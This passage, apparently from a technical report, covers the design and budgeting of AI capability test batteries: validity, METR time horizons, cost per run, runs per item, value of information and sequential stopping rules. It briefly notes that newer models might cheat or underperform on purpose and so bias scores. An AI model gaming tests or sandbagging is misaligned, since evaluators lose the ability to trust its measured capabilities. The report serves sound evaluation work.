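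Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has a reliability of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.50 with success at a real task. The ceiling on that correlation is 0.50/√0.70, or 0.60, so adding similar items can never make the scores account for more than 36% of the variation in the outcome. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the test's length raises its reliability to 0.82, which raises the correlation to 0.54. Quadrupling the length raises the correlation to 0.57.

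Items that cover a missing step on the path to harm can raise the highest correlation a test can have with the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends on planning and troubleshooting, and a perfect test of either skill would have a correlation of 0.60 with it. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.30 with each other, a perfect test that weights them equally would have a correlation of 1.20/√2.6, or 0.74, with the outcome. OpenAI's four High biology tests all concern laboratory troubleshooting, so a fifth test of troubleshooting would probably add less than a test of another step.

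Added items can also lower validity. If the designer had given half the weight to a skill unrelated to either planning or the outcome, the ceiling on validity would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.60/√2, or 0.42. Reliability need not fall, because the new items may measure their own skill consistently, so a designer who checked only reliability would miss the loss of validity.

METR widened its coverage in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical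 arguments less well than people did. These tasks require judgement, which a suite of automatically scored programming tasks mostly leaves out. Scoring may be less reliable when it depends on people's opinions, so a test designer may have to give up some reliability to gain validity.

Results from real work show why the coverage matters. In May, Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's suite. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

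In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes such gaps to how evaluators choose tasks. A computer can score only clear-cut tasks, so benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work. METR's findings support him in part, since agents did worse on its messier tasks. But the two sets of figures also use different models, and their hours may not be comparable, because METR times people who are new to the project. The gap therefore does not directly measure the bias in METR's horizons.

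### Tracking change with a biased test

A biased test can still measure change well. If every METR horizon is too long by the same factor, that factor cancels when an analyst divides one horizon by another, so the doubling time is still correct. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error in their length equals only about five months of progress. A developer could therefore use a precise but biased test to decide when a new model has improved enough to need a fuller evaluation.

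This works only if the bias stays constant. Suppose a model's real success rate rises from 50% to 60% between two versions, while the bias grows from 5 points to 15. Both versions score 45%, and a more precise test would make the evaluator more confident that nothing has changed. Cheating and underperformance could cause this if they become more common in newer models. ErnestScribbler also names a bias that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

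Progress on the test may also differ from progress on the outcome. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where computers can check answers, so progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. Naam argues that the gap between test results and real work is widening. He finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's trend.

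Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no AI measure has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of capability. Analysts need such a scale to say how much a model has improved. Without one, a rise from 40% to 50% on a test may be a small advance in capability or a very large one. Analysts can still rank models, but the problem undermines claims about the speed of progress and any rule that calls for a fuller evaluation after a score rises by a set number of points.

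An evaluator can keep some of the bias constant by retesting older models whenever the set-up, items or scoring rules change. METR did this for many earlier models when it enlarged its suite in January, and found that most of the changes in their horizons came from the new tasks and random noise. Retesting removes differences the evaluator introduced, but not those that come from the models, such as a greater tendency to cheat.

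## What a battery costs and how to divide a fixed budget

Retesting older models, writing harder items and trying stronger set-ups all come out of the same budget, so a designer has to know which costs recur. A developer who uses a battery on ten models pays once to write the items but pays for a new set of runs on each model.

| Cost | Paid once | Paid for every model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | Writing and checking them, building test environments | Replacing items that have leaked or become too easy |
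| Human baselines | Paying people to attempt the items | Nothing, unless the items change |
| Set-up | Connecting the test to the software that runs it | Elicitation for the new model |
| Model runs | Running reference models | Tokens and computers |
| Grading | Writing and testing an automatic grader | Expert graders, reading the records of runs |
| Time | Building the battery | Delay to the release |

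### Items, people and grading

Developers rarely publish what their test items cost. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, with the username flying buttress, used job adverts to estimate that Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, so each would have cost $400 to $2,000. This is an outsider's guess, useful only for the order of magnitude.

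Designers can save money by reusing other people's work. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a benchmark of 68 unsolved math problems that a model must prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language for proofs. They took 50 of the formal statements from a public library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked them.

Lean also makes grading cheap, because a computer can check each new model's proofs. The First Proof project instead asked human experts to grade proofs written in ordinary language. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it needed 30 referees for 39 submissions, with two or three for each, and would have to repeat that work for every new system. But automatic graders can be expensive to write. Another Epoch AI benchmark needs a separate checking program for each problem, and it lost two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise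 correct solutions.

Items also become less useful once models can train on their solutions. The 68 problems were all unsolved in August 2026, but by 29 October Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of them as solved. No model it had tested was trained on data recent enough to include the solutions. Later models will be, and Epoch AI can then compare models only on the remaining problems. A designer should therefore treat part of the cost of writing items as recurring.

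Human baselines cost more as tasks get longer. If an expert charged an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, three 20-hour attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, would cost $6,000.

Trials with novices cost far more. If each of the 153 participants in the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier had worked 20 hours a week at $25 an hour (both figures invented), their time alone would have cost $612,000. On the same assumptions, participants' time would cost $2 million in a trial with 250 people in each group, the minimum for detecting a doubling of the success rate.

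### What model runs cost

Published prices for agent runs range from about a dollar to several hundred dollars. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers nine models and nine benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of running three frontier models on software and research tasks. For cyber tests, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives prices for single tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives them for simulated networks. The most expensive runs in the table come from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

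| Test | Date | Cost of one run | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine agent benchmarks | October 2025 | $1.84 on average | Kapoor and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | $1.43 to $1.87 | Shi and colleagues |
| GAIA | June 2026 | $0.74 to $7.91 | Shi and colleagues |
| Cyber tasks, up to 50 million tokens | undated | about $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| Simulated network, 100 million tokens | July 2026 | $1.19 to $85, depending on the model | AISI |
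| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | up to $300 | Epoch AI |

For the first three rows, the cost per run is the total cost divided by the number of runs. A full pass through a benchmark is still a noticeable expense. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 242 evaluations, each of one agent on one benchmark, cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each.

These prices are much lower than some public estimates. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* examines a claim that each of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts at The Last Ones cost $12,500. That figure is an upper limit because it prices all 100 million tokens as output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens. AISI's figure of $85 per run is for the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

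The FrontierMath Erdős runs show how quickly costs rise when a model usually fails. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and used up its budget on each of the other 66. Its benchmark run cost about $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, bringing the total cost to over $220,000 and the number of solved problems to five. The extra $200,000 paid for three more solutions, at about $67,000 each. Every successful attempt at those three problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped them all.

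Testing the newest models has also become more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. If that trend continued, a developer who spent $10,000 running a battery on this year's best model would need $30,000 to $180,000 to run it on next year's. The range is wide partly because only five to seven models set a record on each of the three benchmarks. The data end in November 2025, so a designer should check current prices before extrapolating.

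Over the same period, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Positive controls near a fixed threshold should therefore become cheaper to run, even as the newest models become more expensive.

### Budgeting for mistakes and delay

A designer can estimate the cost of runs from a pilot. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) finds that estimates from medium-difficulty tasks alone can understate the cost of the full benchmark, and that costs on a public leaderboard differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. A pilot should therefore include hard items and record the tokens that each run uses.

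Some of the budget will go on runs that turn out to be useless. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one agent's results because they discovered, after paying for its runs, that it had access to leaked test data. Testing the whole procedure on a cheap model first would catch some of these faults. One run of DeepSeek V4-Pro on AISI's simulated networks cost $1.19, so an evaluator could make 70 trial runs for the price of one with Opus.

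Running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines let Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours. But an evaluation takes at least as long as its longest run. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that the best Opus 4.6 run on The Last Ones took about ten hours, and an Erdős attempt can take three days. If each day of delay cost a developer $100,000 (an invented figure), waiting three days would cost 15 times as much as Astra's benchmark run. Writing items and measuring human baselines take much longer, so developers should do both before the model is ready.

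### How many runs to give each item

Suppose a new item costs c_item to write and check, and each run costs c_run. With n items and m runs of each, the total cost is:

B = n × (c_item + m × c_run)

The variance of the score, as explained earlier, is (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n, where σ_b² is the variance between items and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one item. Solving the cost equation for n and substituting gives:

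Var(score) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) × (c_item + m × c_run) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on m. One is m × σ_b² × c_run, which grows with more runs because they leave less money for items. The other is σ_w² × c_item/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs is:

m = √( (c_item × σ_w²) / (c_run × σ_b²) )

The budget cancels out, so a designer with more money should buy more items and keep the number of runs per item the same.

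For example, if an item costs $2,000, a run costs $50, and the variances are those used earlier (0.16 between items and 0.08 within them), the formula gives √(40 × 0.5), or about 4.5 runs per item. The table shows what a budget of $100,000 would buy.

| Runs per item | Items | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 47 | 6.5 points |
| 4 | 45 | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 44 | 6.3 points |
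| 10 | 40 | 6.5 points |
| 25 | 30 | 7.4 points |

Any number of runs from two to ten gives a standard error within about 3% of the lowest achievable, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough.

The best number of runs depends on how consistent the model is. Mustahsan and colleagues' results for GPT-5 on the easier GAIA questions imply a variance ratio of about 0.3, which makes three or four runs best at these prices. Their results for GPT-4o on the hardest questions imply a ratio of 2.3, which makes nine or ten best.

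The best number of runs per item also depends on how many models will take the test. If ten models will take it, each model's share of a $2,000 item is $200, and the best number of runs falls from 4.5 to 1.4. A designer who expects the items to leak or become too easy after two or three models should plan for more runs per item.

If the items already exist, c_item is zero and the formula gives a number below one, so the evaluator should run every item once before repeating any. After that, the evaluator can repeat old items or write new ones. Suppose the evaluator in the illustration already has 250 items and $100,000 to spend. Running each item once and spending the rest on new ones gives 292 items in total and a standard error of 2.9 points. Running the original 250 items eight times each gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The best plan is again four or five runs of each item, with about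 20 new items, but it is only slightly better than the second plan.

The same reasoning applies to items that share a source, such as a simulated network or a codebase. If a source costs c_source to build, each item within it costs c_item including its runs, and results within a source have a correlation of ρ, the best number of items per source is:

v = √( (c_source / c_item) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

With hypothetical figures of $10,000 per source, $500 per item and a correlation of 0.3, this gives about seven items. Raising the correlation to 0.74, which Qiu estimated for problems made from one template, reduces that to two or three.

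Both formulas minimise the error in an average score for tasks of the same kind. An evaluator who needs to rule out a rare success on a particular task has to run that task as many times as the upper bound requires.

### Showing that a score is precise

When the items are fixed, it is best to start by running each one once, but this gives little evidence of how precise the score is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose spending a small part of the budget on repeat runs to get that evidence.

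They used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for 16 model configurations (versions of models with particular settings). Each configuration had attempted each of 880 tasks five times. The goal was to estimate a configuration's average over all 4,400 results with a budget of 1,100 results. Their method picks one attempt at every task and a second attempt at 220 randomly chosen tasks, all before seeing any results. It then counts how often the two attempts at a task disagree. Few disagreements suggest that the unseen attempts would not change the score much, so the interval can be narrower.

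The comparison method, uniform sampling, picks 1,100 of the 4,400 attempts at random. It leaves out about 24% of the tasks and samples others several times. Cheng and colleagues simulated both methods 1,000 times for each configuration and budget. In the next table, a ratio below 1 means their method did better.

| Tasks repeated | Attempts seen | Median ratio of interval widths | Median ratio of squared errors | Configurations with narrower intervals |
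| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 880 | 1.56 | 0.11 | 0 of 16 |
| 15 | 895 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 9 of 16 |
| 88 | 968 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 14 of 16 |
| 220 | 1,100 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 15 of 16 |
| 880 | 1,760 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 14 of 16 |

With 1,100 attempts, the intervals were narrower for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%. In the first row, covering every task once cut the squared error by 89%, but the interval was 56% wider than with uniform sampling. With one attempt per task, a valid interval has to allow for both a model that always gets the same result on a task and one whose results vary, because an evaluator needs repeats to tell them apart.

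The method worked well on LiveCodeBench because the models were consistent, with all five attempts agreeing on 89% of tasks in the median configuration. The method did much worse on recorded agent runs, where each result came from up to two attempts in sequence. Its intervals on those runs were narrower than with uniform sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. Skipping a few tasks to allow more repeats made the intervals about 30% wider than with uniform sampling.

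These intervals are for accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks, not on new tasks of the same kind. The median configuration needed 1,100 attempts with the new method, and 1,760 with uniform sampling, to get intervals that averaged 4 points wide. But if a model solved half of the 880 tasks in one attempt each, the interval for new tasks would be about 6.6 points wide. The method is therefore of limited use for most release decisions.

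### Longer runs or more runs

An evaluator can also divide the budget between more runs and a higher token limit on each run. AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a hypothetical example, a run costs $2 at the lower limit and $10 at the higher one, and the lower limit reduces a model's score from 58% to 50%. A budget of $1,000 buys 500 items at the lower limit, with a standard error of 2.2 points and a total error of 8.3 points including the 8-point bias. The same budget buys only 100 items at the higher limit, but the total error is 4.9 points.

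To choose a limit, AISI suggests plotting the cost per success at several limits and finding the lowest point. Above that limit, the evaluator pays mostly to prolong runs that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to estimate an attacker's cheapest option, but it is less suitable for finding the most a model can do, because some tasks may be solved only at higher limits. On one Erdős problem, Astra's two successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384.

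Stopping runs early when their outcome looks certain also saves money. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on other agents' past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and stopped a run when either classifier's confidence passed a threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed an agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average.

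If costs fell by the same 26%, the savings would pay for 35% more runs on new items. That would reduce a standard error of 5 points to 4.3, or to a total error of 4.4 if the 1.1-point change is treated as bias. For a test whose standard error is already 2 points, the bias would cancel the gain. The bias could also be larger for a new frontier model, because the classifiers were trained on older agents' runs, and a stronger model may recover from positions where those agents failed. An evaluator who wants to show that a capability is absent should therefore let apparently failing runs continue to the limit.

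## Deciding whether a longer battery is justified

A longer battery is worth its cost only if the new results could change a decision, and if no other use of the money would improve that decision more. An evaluator can check this in five steps:

1. Name the decision, including the actions open to the developer and the score at which it would switch from one to another.
2. Find how far the current score lies from that cut-off, measured in standard errors.
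3. Estimate how much accuracy the extra items would add.
4. Put a price on that accuracy and subtract the cost of the items.
5. Compare the result with the next best use of the money.

The first two steps rule out many extensions. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, so adding questions to ProtocolQA, the one High test on which Astra missed the cut-off, would not reverse that decision. Adding virology questions would not reverse it either, because Astra's virology score is already about nine standard errors above the cut-off.

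*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies similar rules to companies' trials of AI tools. It assigns no information value to a trial that can't measure the uncertain quantity. It also recommends against any trial whose information is worth less than its cost, unless the company states another reason for running it.

### What length adds to the AUC

For the third step, an evaluator can predict how much better a longer battery would separate capable models from others. Suppose that the true scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the two averages are d standard deviations apart. Chance error widens both curves, so the groups overlap more in the observed scores. If r is the test's reliability among models of the same group, then:

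AUC = Φ( d × √r / √2 )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table is based on an assumed true separation of two standard deviations and initial reliability of 0.70. It uses the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate the reliability of the longer tests.

| Length | Reliability | AUC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.70 | 0.88 | 65% |
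| Doubled | 0.82 | 0.90 | 70% |
| Quadrupled | 0.90 | 0.91 | 73% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.92 | 76% |

Quadrupling the length of the test raises the AUC by only 0.03, and no length raises it above 0.92. But a small gain in AUC can matter at the cut-off in use. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the longer test catches 73% of capable models instead of 65%. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is capable and that missing one costs $10 million. The longer test is then worth about $80,000 more per model tested than the shorter one.

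Lengthening a test helps more when the original is unreliable. With a reliability of 0.30, quadrupling the test's length raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.87. For a test that is already fairly reliable, better items help more than extra ones. If replacing the items with the same number of better ones raised the true separation from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations, with reliability still at 0.70, the AUC would be 0.93, which is higher than the old items could reach at any length.

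### Comparing a short battery with a long one

An evaluator might prefer to measure the gain directly by giving both batteries to the same reference models. This calls for a paired test, because a model that scores high on one battery will usually score high on the other. *pROC*, which describes a software package for ROC curves, uses a method that works as follows here:

1. Run every reference model on the long battery, and compute a second score from the short battery's items alone.
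2. Draw a new set of models at random from the originals, with replacement, keeping the numbers of capable and other models the same.
3. Calculate both AUCs for this set, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat the last two steps 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the differences is the standard error.
5. Divide the difference in the original data by this standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

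With 30 reference models, the significance test will rarely detect a gain as small as the one in the table. Suppose 10 of the models are capable and 20 are not, and the long battery contains the short one plus three times as many new items. The expected gain is 0.029. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from about 0.086 to 0.039, which is still larger than the gain. The test has about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference, and raising that chance to 80% would require roughly 150 capable and 150 incapable models.

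Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of patients a paired comparison needs for 80% power when the weaker test has an AUC of 0.80. Each row shows a range because the number depends on how closely the two tests' results are correlated and whether they are continuous scores or ratings on a short scale.

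| Gain in AUC | Patients needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 909 to 3,709 |
| 0.04 | 225 to 919 |
| 0.10 | 36 to 142 |

Even a gain of 0.10 would take 72 patients in total to detect. *Frailty Assessment in Polymyalgia Rheumatica* compared two questionnaires on 52 patients, nine of whom were frail. The AUCs were 0.96 and 0.90, and the p-value for the difference was 0.35. A gap of 0.06 would be large for two versions of a capability test, but with only nine positive cases the researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance.

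A non-significant result with 30 models is therefore no evidence that the extra items are useless. *Ready to ROC?* explains how to estimate the power of such a comparison by simulation before paying for any runs. If the power is low, the predicted gain is a better guide than the measured gain.

### Putting a price on 120 more items

The AUC describes how a battery performs across many models. When a developer has one model, with a score close to the cut-off, value-of-information analysis is a more direct way to decide whether to run a longer battery. The value of information is the expected loss that a further measurement would avoid by improving the decision.

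In this invented example, a model has taken 40 items and its score has a standard error of 7.5 points. The developer will release the model if the score is below the cut-off and hold it back otherwise. A wrong choice costs $2 million for each point between the model's true score and the cut-off. The developer is considering 120 more items of the same kind, which would halve the standard error to 3.75 points.

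The new results will move the estimated score. Before seeing them, the evaluator can calculate the standard deviation of that movement:

s = √( SE_now² − SE_later² )

In this case, s is √(56.25 − 14.06), or 6.5 points. If the current score is D points from the cut-off and K is the loss per point, the extension is worth:

value = K × s × [ φ(u) − u × (1 − Φ(u)) ], where u = D / s

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. The formula averages over all the results the new items might give. The developer gains nothing from results that leave the estimate on the same side of the cut-off, because its decision stays the same. If the estimate crosses the cut-off, the developer changes its decision and avoids a loss that grows with the distance past the cut-off. According to *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023),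 Raiffa and Schlaifer first discussed the integral behind this calculation in the 1960s.

| Distance from the cut-off | Chance that the estimate crosses it | Value of 120 more items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 50% | $5.2 million |
| 5 points | 22% | $1.6 million |
| 10 points | 6% | $350,000 |
| 15 points | 1% | $46,000 |
| 20 points | 0.1% | $3,700 |

At the illustrative prices used earlier, $2,000 to write an item and $50 to run it, the extension costs $246,000. It is clearly worth buying at 5 points from the cut-off, breaks even at about 11, and is clearly not worth buying at 15. If writing the items also delayed the release by a week, at $100,000 a day, the extension would be worth buying only within about 7 points of the cut-off.

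Before designing an extension, the evaluator can quickly calculate the most it could be worth by replacing s with the current standard error of 7.5. This gives the value of knowing the true score exactly, which no test of the same kind can exceed. For a score 15 points from the cut-off, that value is about $127,000, so the evaluator can reject any extension that costs more.

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, recommend choosing the study size with the greatest expected net benefit, which is the value of the information minus the cost of collecting it. For the model 5 points from the cut-off:

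| Further items | Later standard error | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5.3 points | $984,000 | $82,000 | $902,000 |
| 120 | 3.8 points | $1,646,000 | $246,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 200 | 3.1 points | $1,858,000 | $410,000 | $1,448,000 |
| 360 | 2.4 points | $2,024,000 | $738,000 | $1,286,000 |

The net benefit is almost the same for 120 items as for 200, so the designer doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

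Jackson and colleagues also multiply the benefit per person by the number of people a decision will affect. Similarly, a developer can spread the cost of new items over every model that will take them. If each model is 15 points from the cut-off, the items are worth about $40,000 per model after subtracting the cost of its runs. Six such models would repay the $240,000 spent on writing the items, provided the items did not leak first.

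### Changing the assumptions

The value of extending the battery is proportional to the loss per point. If the loss were $200,000 per point instead of $2 million, the extension for the model 5 points away would be worth $165,000, less than it costs. The value also depends on the kind of items added. If the 120 new items came from the same few templates as the old ones and reduced the standard error only to 6 points, the extension for that model would be worth about $600,000 at $2 million per point, down from $1.6 million.

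The calculation also assumes that the developer had no view about the model before the test. Suppose it had other evidence, such as results from similar models, with as much weight as the 40 items. If the test puts the model 5 points below the cut-off, the extension is worth about $1.4 million when the other evidence puts the model exactly at the cut-off, but only $20,000 when that evidence puts it 15 points below.

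Losses are often unequal as well. If releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm per point as holding back a safe one, the developer should release only when the score is at least 0.9 standard errors below the cut-off. That margin is 6.8 points after 40 items and 3.4 points after 160. The evaluator should then measure the score's distance from this stricter line, because the decision changes there.

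Developers may also have more than two options, such as releasing a model only to selected customers. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for three options. Applied to a trial of three inhaler treatments, the formula gave a value of perfect information of $1,019 per patient, close to the $976 they got by resampling the data. They warn that the method can mislead if the uncertainty doesn't follow a bell curve. This matters most far from the cut-off, where the answer depends on the thin tail of the curve, so the $46,000 estimate at 15 points is less reliable than the $1.6 million estimate at 5 points.

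### Losses that nobody can price

A figure like $1.6 million is less precise than it looks. Nobody has an empirical basis for a loss of $2 million per point, and the example above shows that the prior evidence alone can change the answer by a factor of about 70. A critic could also object that nobody can put a price on a catastrophe or state the odds that a new kind of model is dangerous.

The developer still has to decide whether to buy more items, but it can do so without knowing exactly what a catastrophe would cost. It can calculate the loss per point at which the extension would just repay its cost. This break-even loss is about $300,000 at 5 points from the cut-off and $10.6 million at 15 points. People who can't agree on the cost of a catastrophe may well agree that it is above $300,000 per point.

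The evaluator can repeat the calculation over a range of prior odds. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) sets out methods for using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If the recommendation is the same across the range, disagreement about the prior odds doesn't matter. For example, with a score 15 points below the cut-off, even someone whose other evidence puts the model exactly at the cut-off would value the extension at only $110,000, less than it costs. If the recommendation changes within the range, the developer should publish the assumption it depends on.

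A very large loss also doesn't justify testing without end. If releasing a dangerous model caused a thousand times as much loss per point as an unnecessary delay, the safety margin would be 2.4 standard errors, or 18 points after 40 items. The developer would hold back a model that scored 15 points below the cut-off, which is within that margin, and would pay for more items only if releasing the model safely were worth the expense. The loss per point cancels out when the developer compares two ways of improving the same decision, because it multiplies the value of both.

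Developers who refuse to put a price on the losses can instead use a method suggested in *Value of Information*, in which decision-makers state how much they would pay for a given reduction in uncertainty. This puts benefits and costs on the same scale, but it assigns value to precision even when no result would change the decision.

### Stopping early

The calculations above fix the number of new items in advance. In a sequential test, the evaluator instead checks results as they arrive and stops once the results are clear enough. Wald developed the method for quality control.

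As an illustration, suppose that a success rate of 10% is dangerous and a rate of 2% is acceptable. The evaluator keeps a running likelihood ratio for a rate of 10% against one of 2%:

1. Start at 1.
2. After a success, multiply by 5, which is 0.10/0.02.
3. After a failure, multiply by 0.918, which is 0.90/0.98.
4. Clear the model if the ratio falls to 1/20, and flag it if the ratio reaches 10. Otherwise, do another run.

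With these limits, the evaluator clears a model with a 10% success rate at most 5% of the time and flags one with a 2% success rate at most 10% of the time. A fixed-length test that allows up to three successes needs 76 runs to achieve similar error rates.

| True success rate | Average runs, sequential test | Saving compared with 76 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 36 | 53% |
| 1% | 44 | 42% |
| 2% | 53 | 30% |

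Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving depends on the two rates being compared and the error limits. Testing a model whose true rate is between the two can take longer than the fixed test would. For example, if the model has four widely spaced successes, the evaluator can't clear it before run 115. The plan therefore needs a maximum length and a rule for what to do if the test reaches it.

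Evaluators who work in batches can use a group sequential test, which allows a set number of checks and applies a stricter standard at each one. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this to 206 models on a public ranking of systems that handle images and text. They saved 80% of the cost by stopping once the interval narrowed to 2.5 points on either side of the score. They also describe a rule that stops once a model is confidently above or below a threshold. This rule suits release decisions better, because even a wide interval is enough if the threshold lies well outside it.

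Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a test when a Bayesian interval is narrow or has nearly stopped shrinking. In nine trials, each planned as about 200 items with ten runs of each, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. Pilditch expects smaller savings for tests planned with fewer runs. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, to avoid stopping before a rare success appears. None of the nine trials had a success rate that low, but Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. In a simulation, 94% intervals from the statistical model for pass-or-fail items contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so a developer shouldn't clear an AI model based on such an interval alone.

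Sequential testing mainly reduces the number of runs. If each item costs $2,000 and each run costs $50, commissioning items in batches and repeating the value-of-information calculation after each batch saves more money.

### Extending a test until the model passes

Sequential tests are valid because their limits allow for repeated checks. An evaluator can't simply extend an ordinary test after a bad result, because its limits are set for a single check.

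Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a 10% success rate and starts with 29 runs, none of which may succeed. If the test doesn't clear the model, the evaluator extends it to 46 runs with one success allowed, then if necessary to 61 with two, and then to 76 with three. Each rule alone would clear a model with a 10% success rate at most 5% of the time. Used one after another, they would clear it 10% of the time, and further extensions would raise that figure.

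The procedure in this section creates the same risk, because the evaluator extends the battery when the score is close to the cut-off. Before the first run, the evaluator therefore has to plan for a possible extension. One simple way is to split the 5% risk equally between the original test and a separate test on fresh runs. The 2.5% limit on each raises the first test from 29 runs to 36. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tests that allow no successes. If the evaluator chooses the number of runs or the passing rule after seeing results, the combined rule needs its own calibration.

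Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, offer a more flexible method. At each check, the evaluator calculates the probability that the ordinary test would reach significance at its planned size, assuming the remaining results come from a model for which the hypothesis under test is true. The evaluator can stop once that probability passes a set limit, and the false-alarm rate stays under control no matter when this occurs. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that intervals from methods that choose items adaptively may fail if the evaluator keeps checking them and stops when the results look good enough.

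Pilditch points out that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped. That is correct for someone who accepts the prior, but a regulator who doesn't will want to know how often the whole procedure clears dangerous models, and unplanned extensions increase that rate. Kaur recommends that developers register their sampling plan and decision criteria before testing.

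### When the money does more elsewhere

Once a battery is moderately long, money is often better spent on improving elicitation than on adding items. Suppose a model has taken 160 items and scored 15 points below the cut-off, with a standard error of 3.75 points. The evaluators think a stronger set-up would raise the score by about 8 points, give or take 6. Running the same items again with that set-up would measure the gain with a standard error of, say, 3 points. At $2 million per point, this is worth about $480,000. Another 480 items with the old set-up would cost $984,000 and be worth about $36,000, even after allowing for the expected gain. The new score may still be too low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance.

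If it is unclear where the cut-off should be, as with Astra's Critical biology tests, the money is better spent on testing a positive control than on adding items.

Adding harder items is the best way to extend a battery when every recent model passes most of the existing ones, or when no existing item is near the threshold. Evaluators can also get more information from a hard task by breaking it into steps. If a model fails all 40 attempts at a four-step task, its success rate could still be as high as 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. If the evaluator instead starts the model at the beginning of each step ten times, and it fails every time, the upper bound on completing all four steps in a row is about 0.006%.

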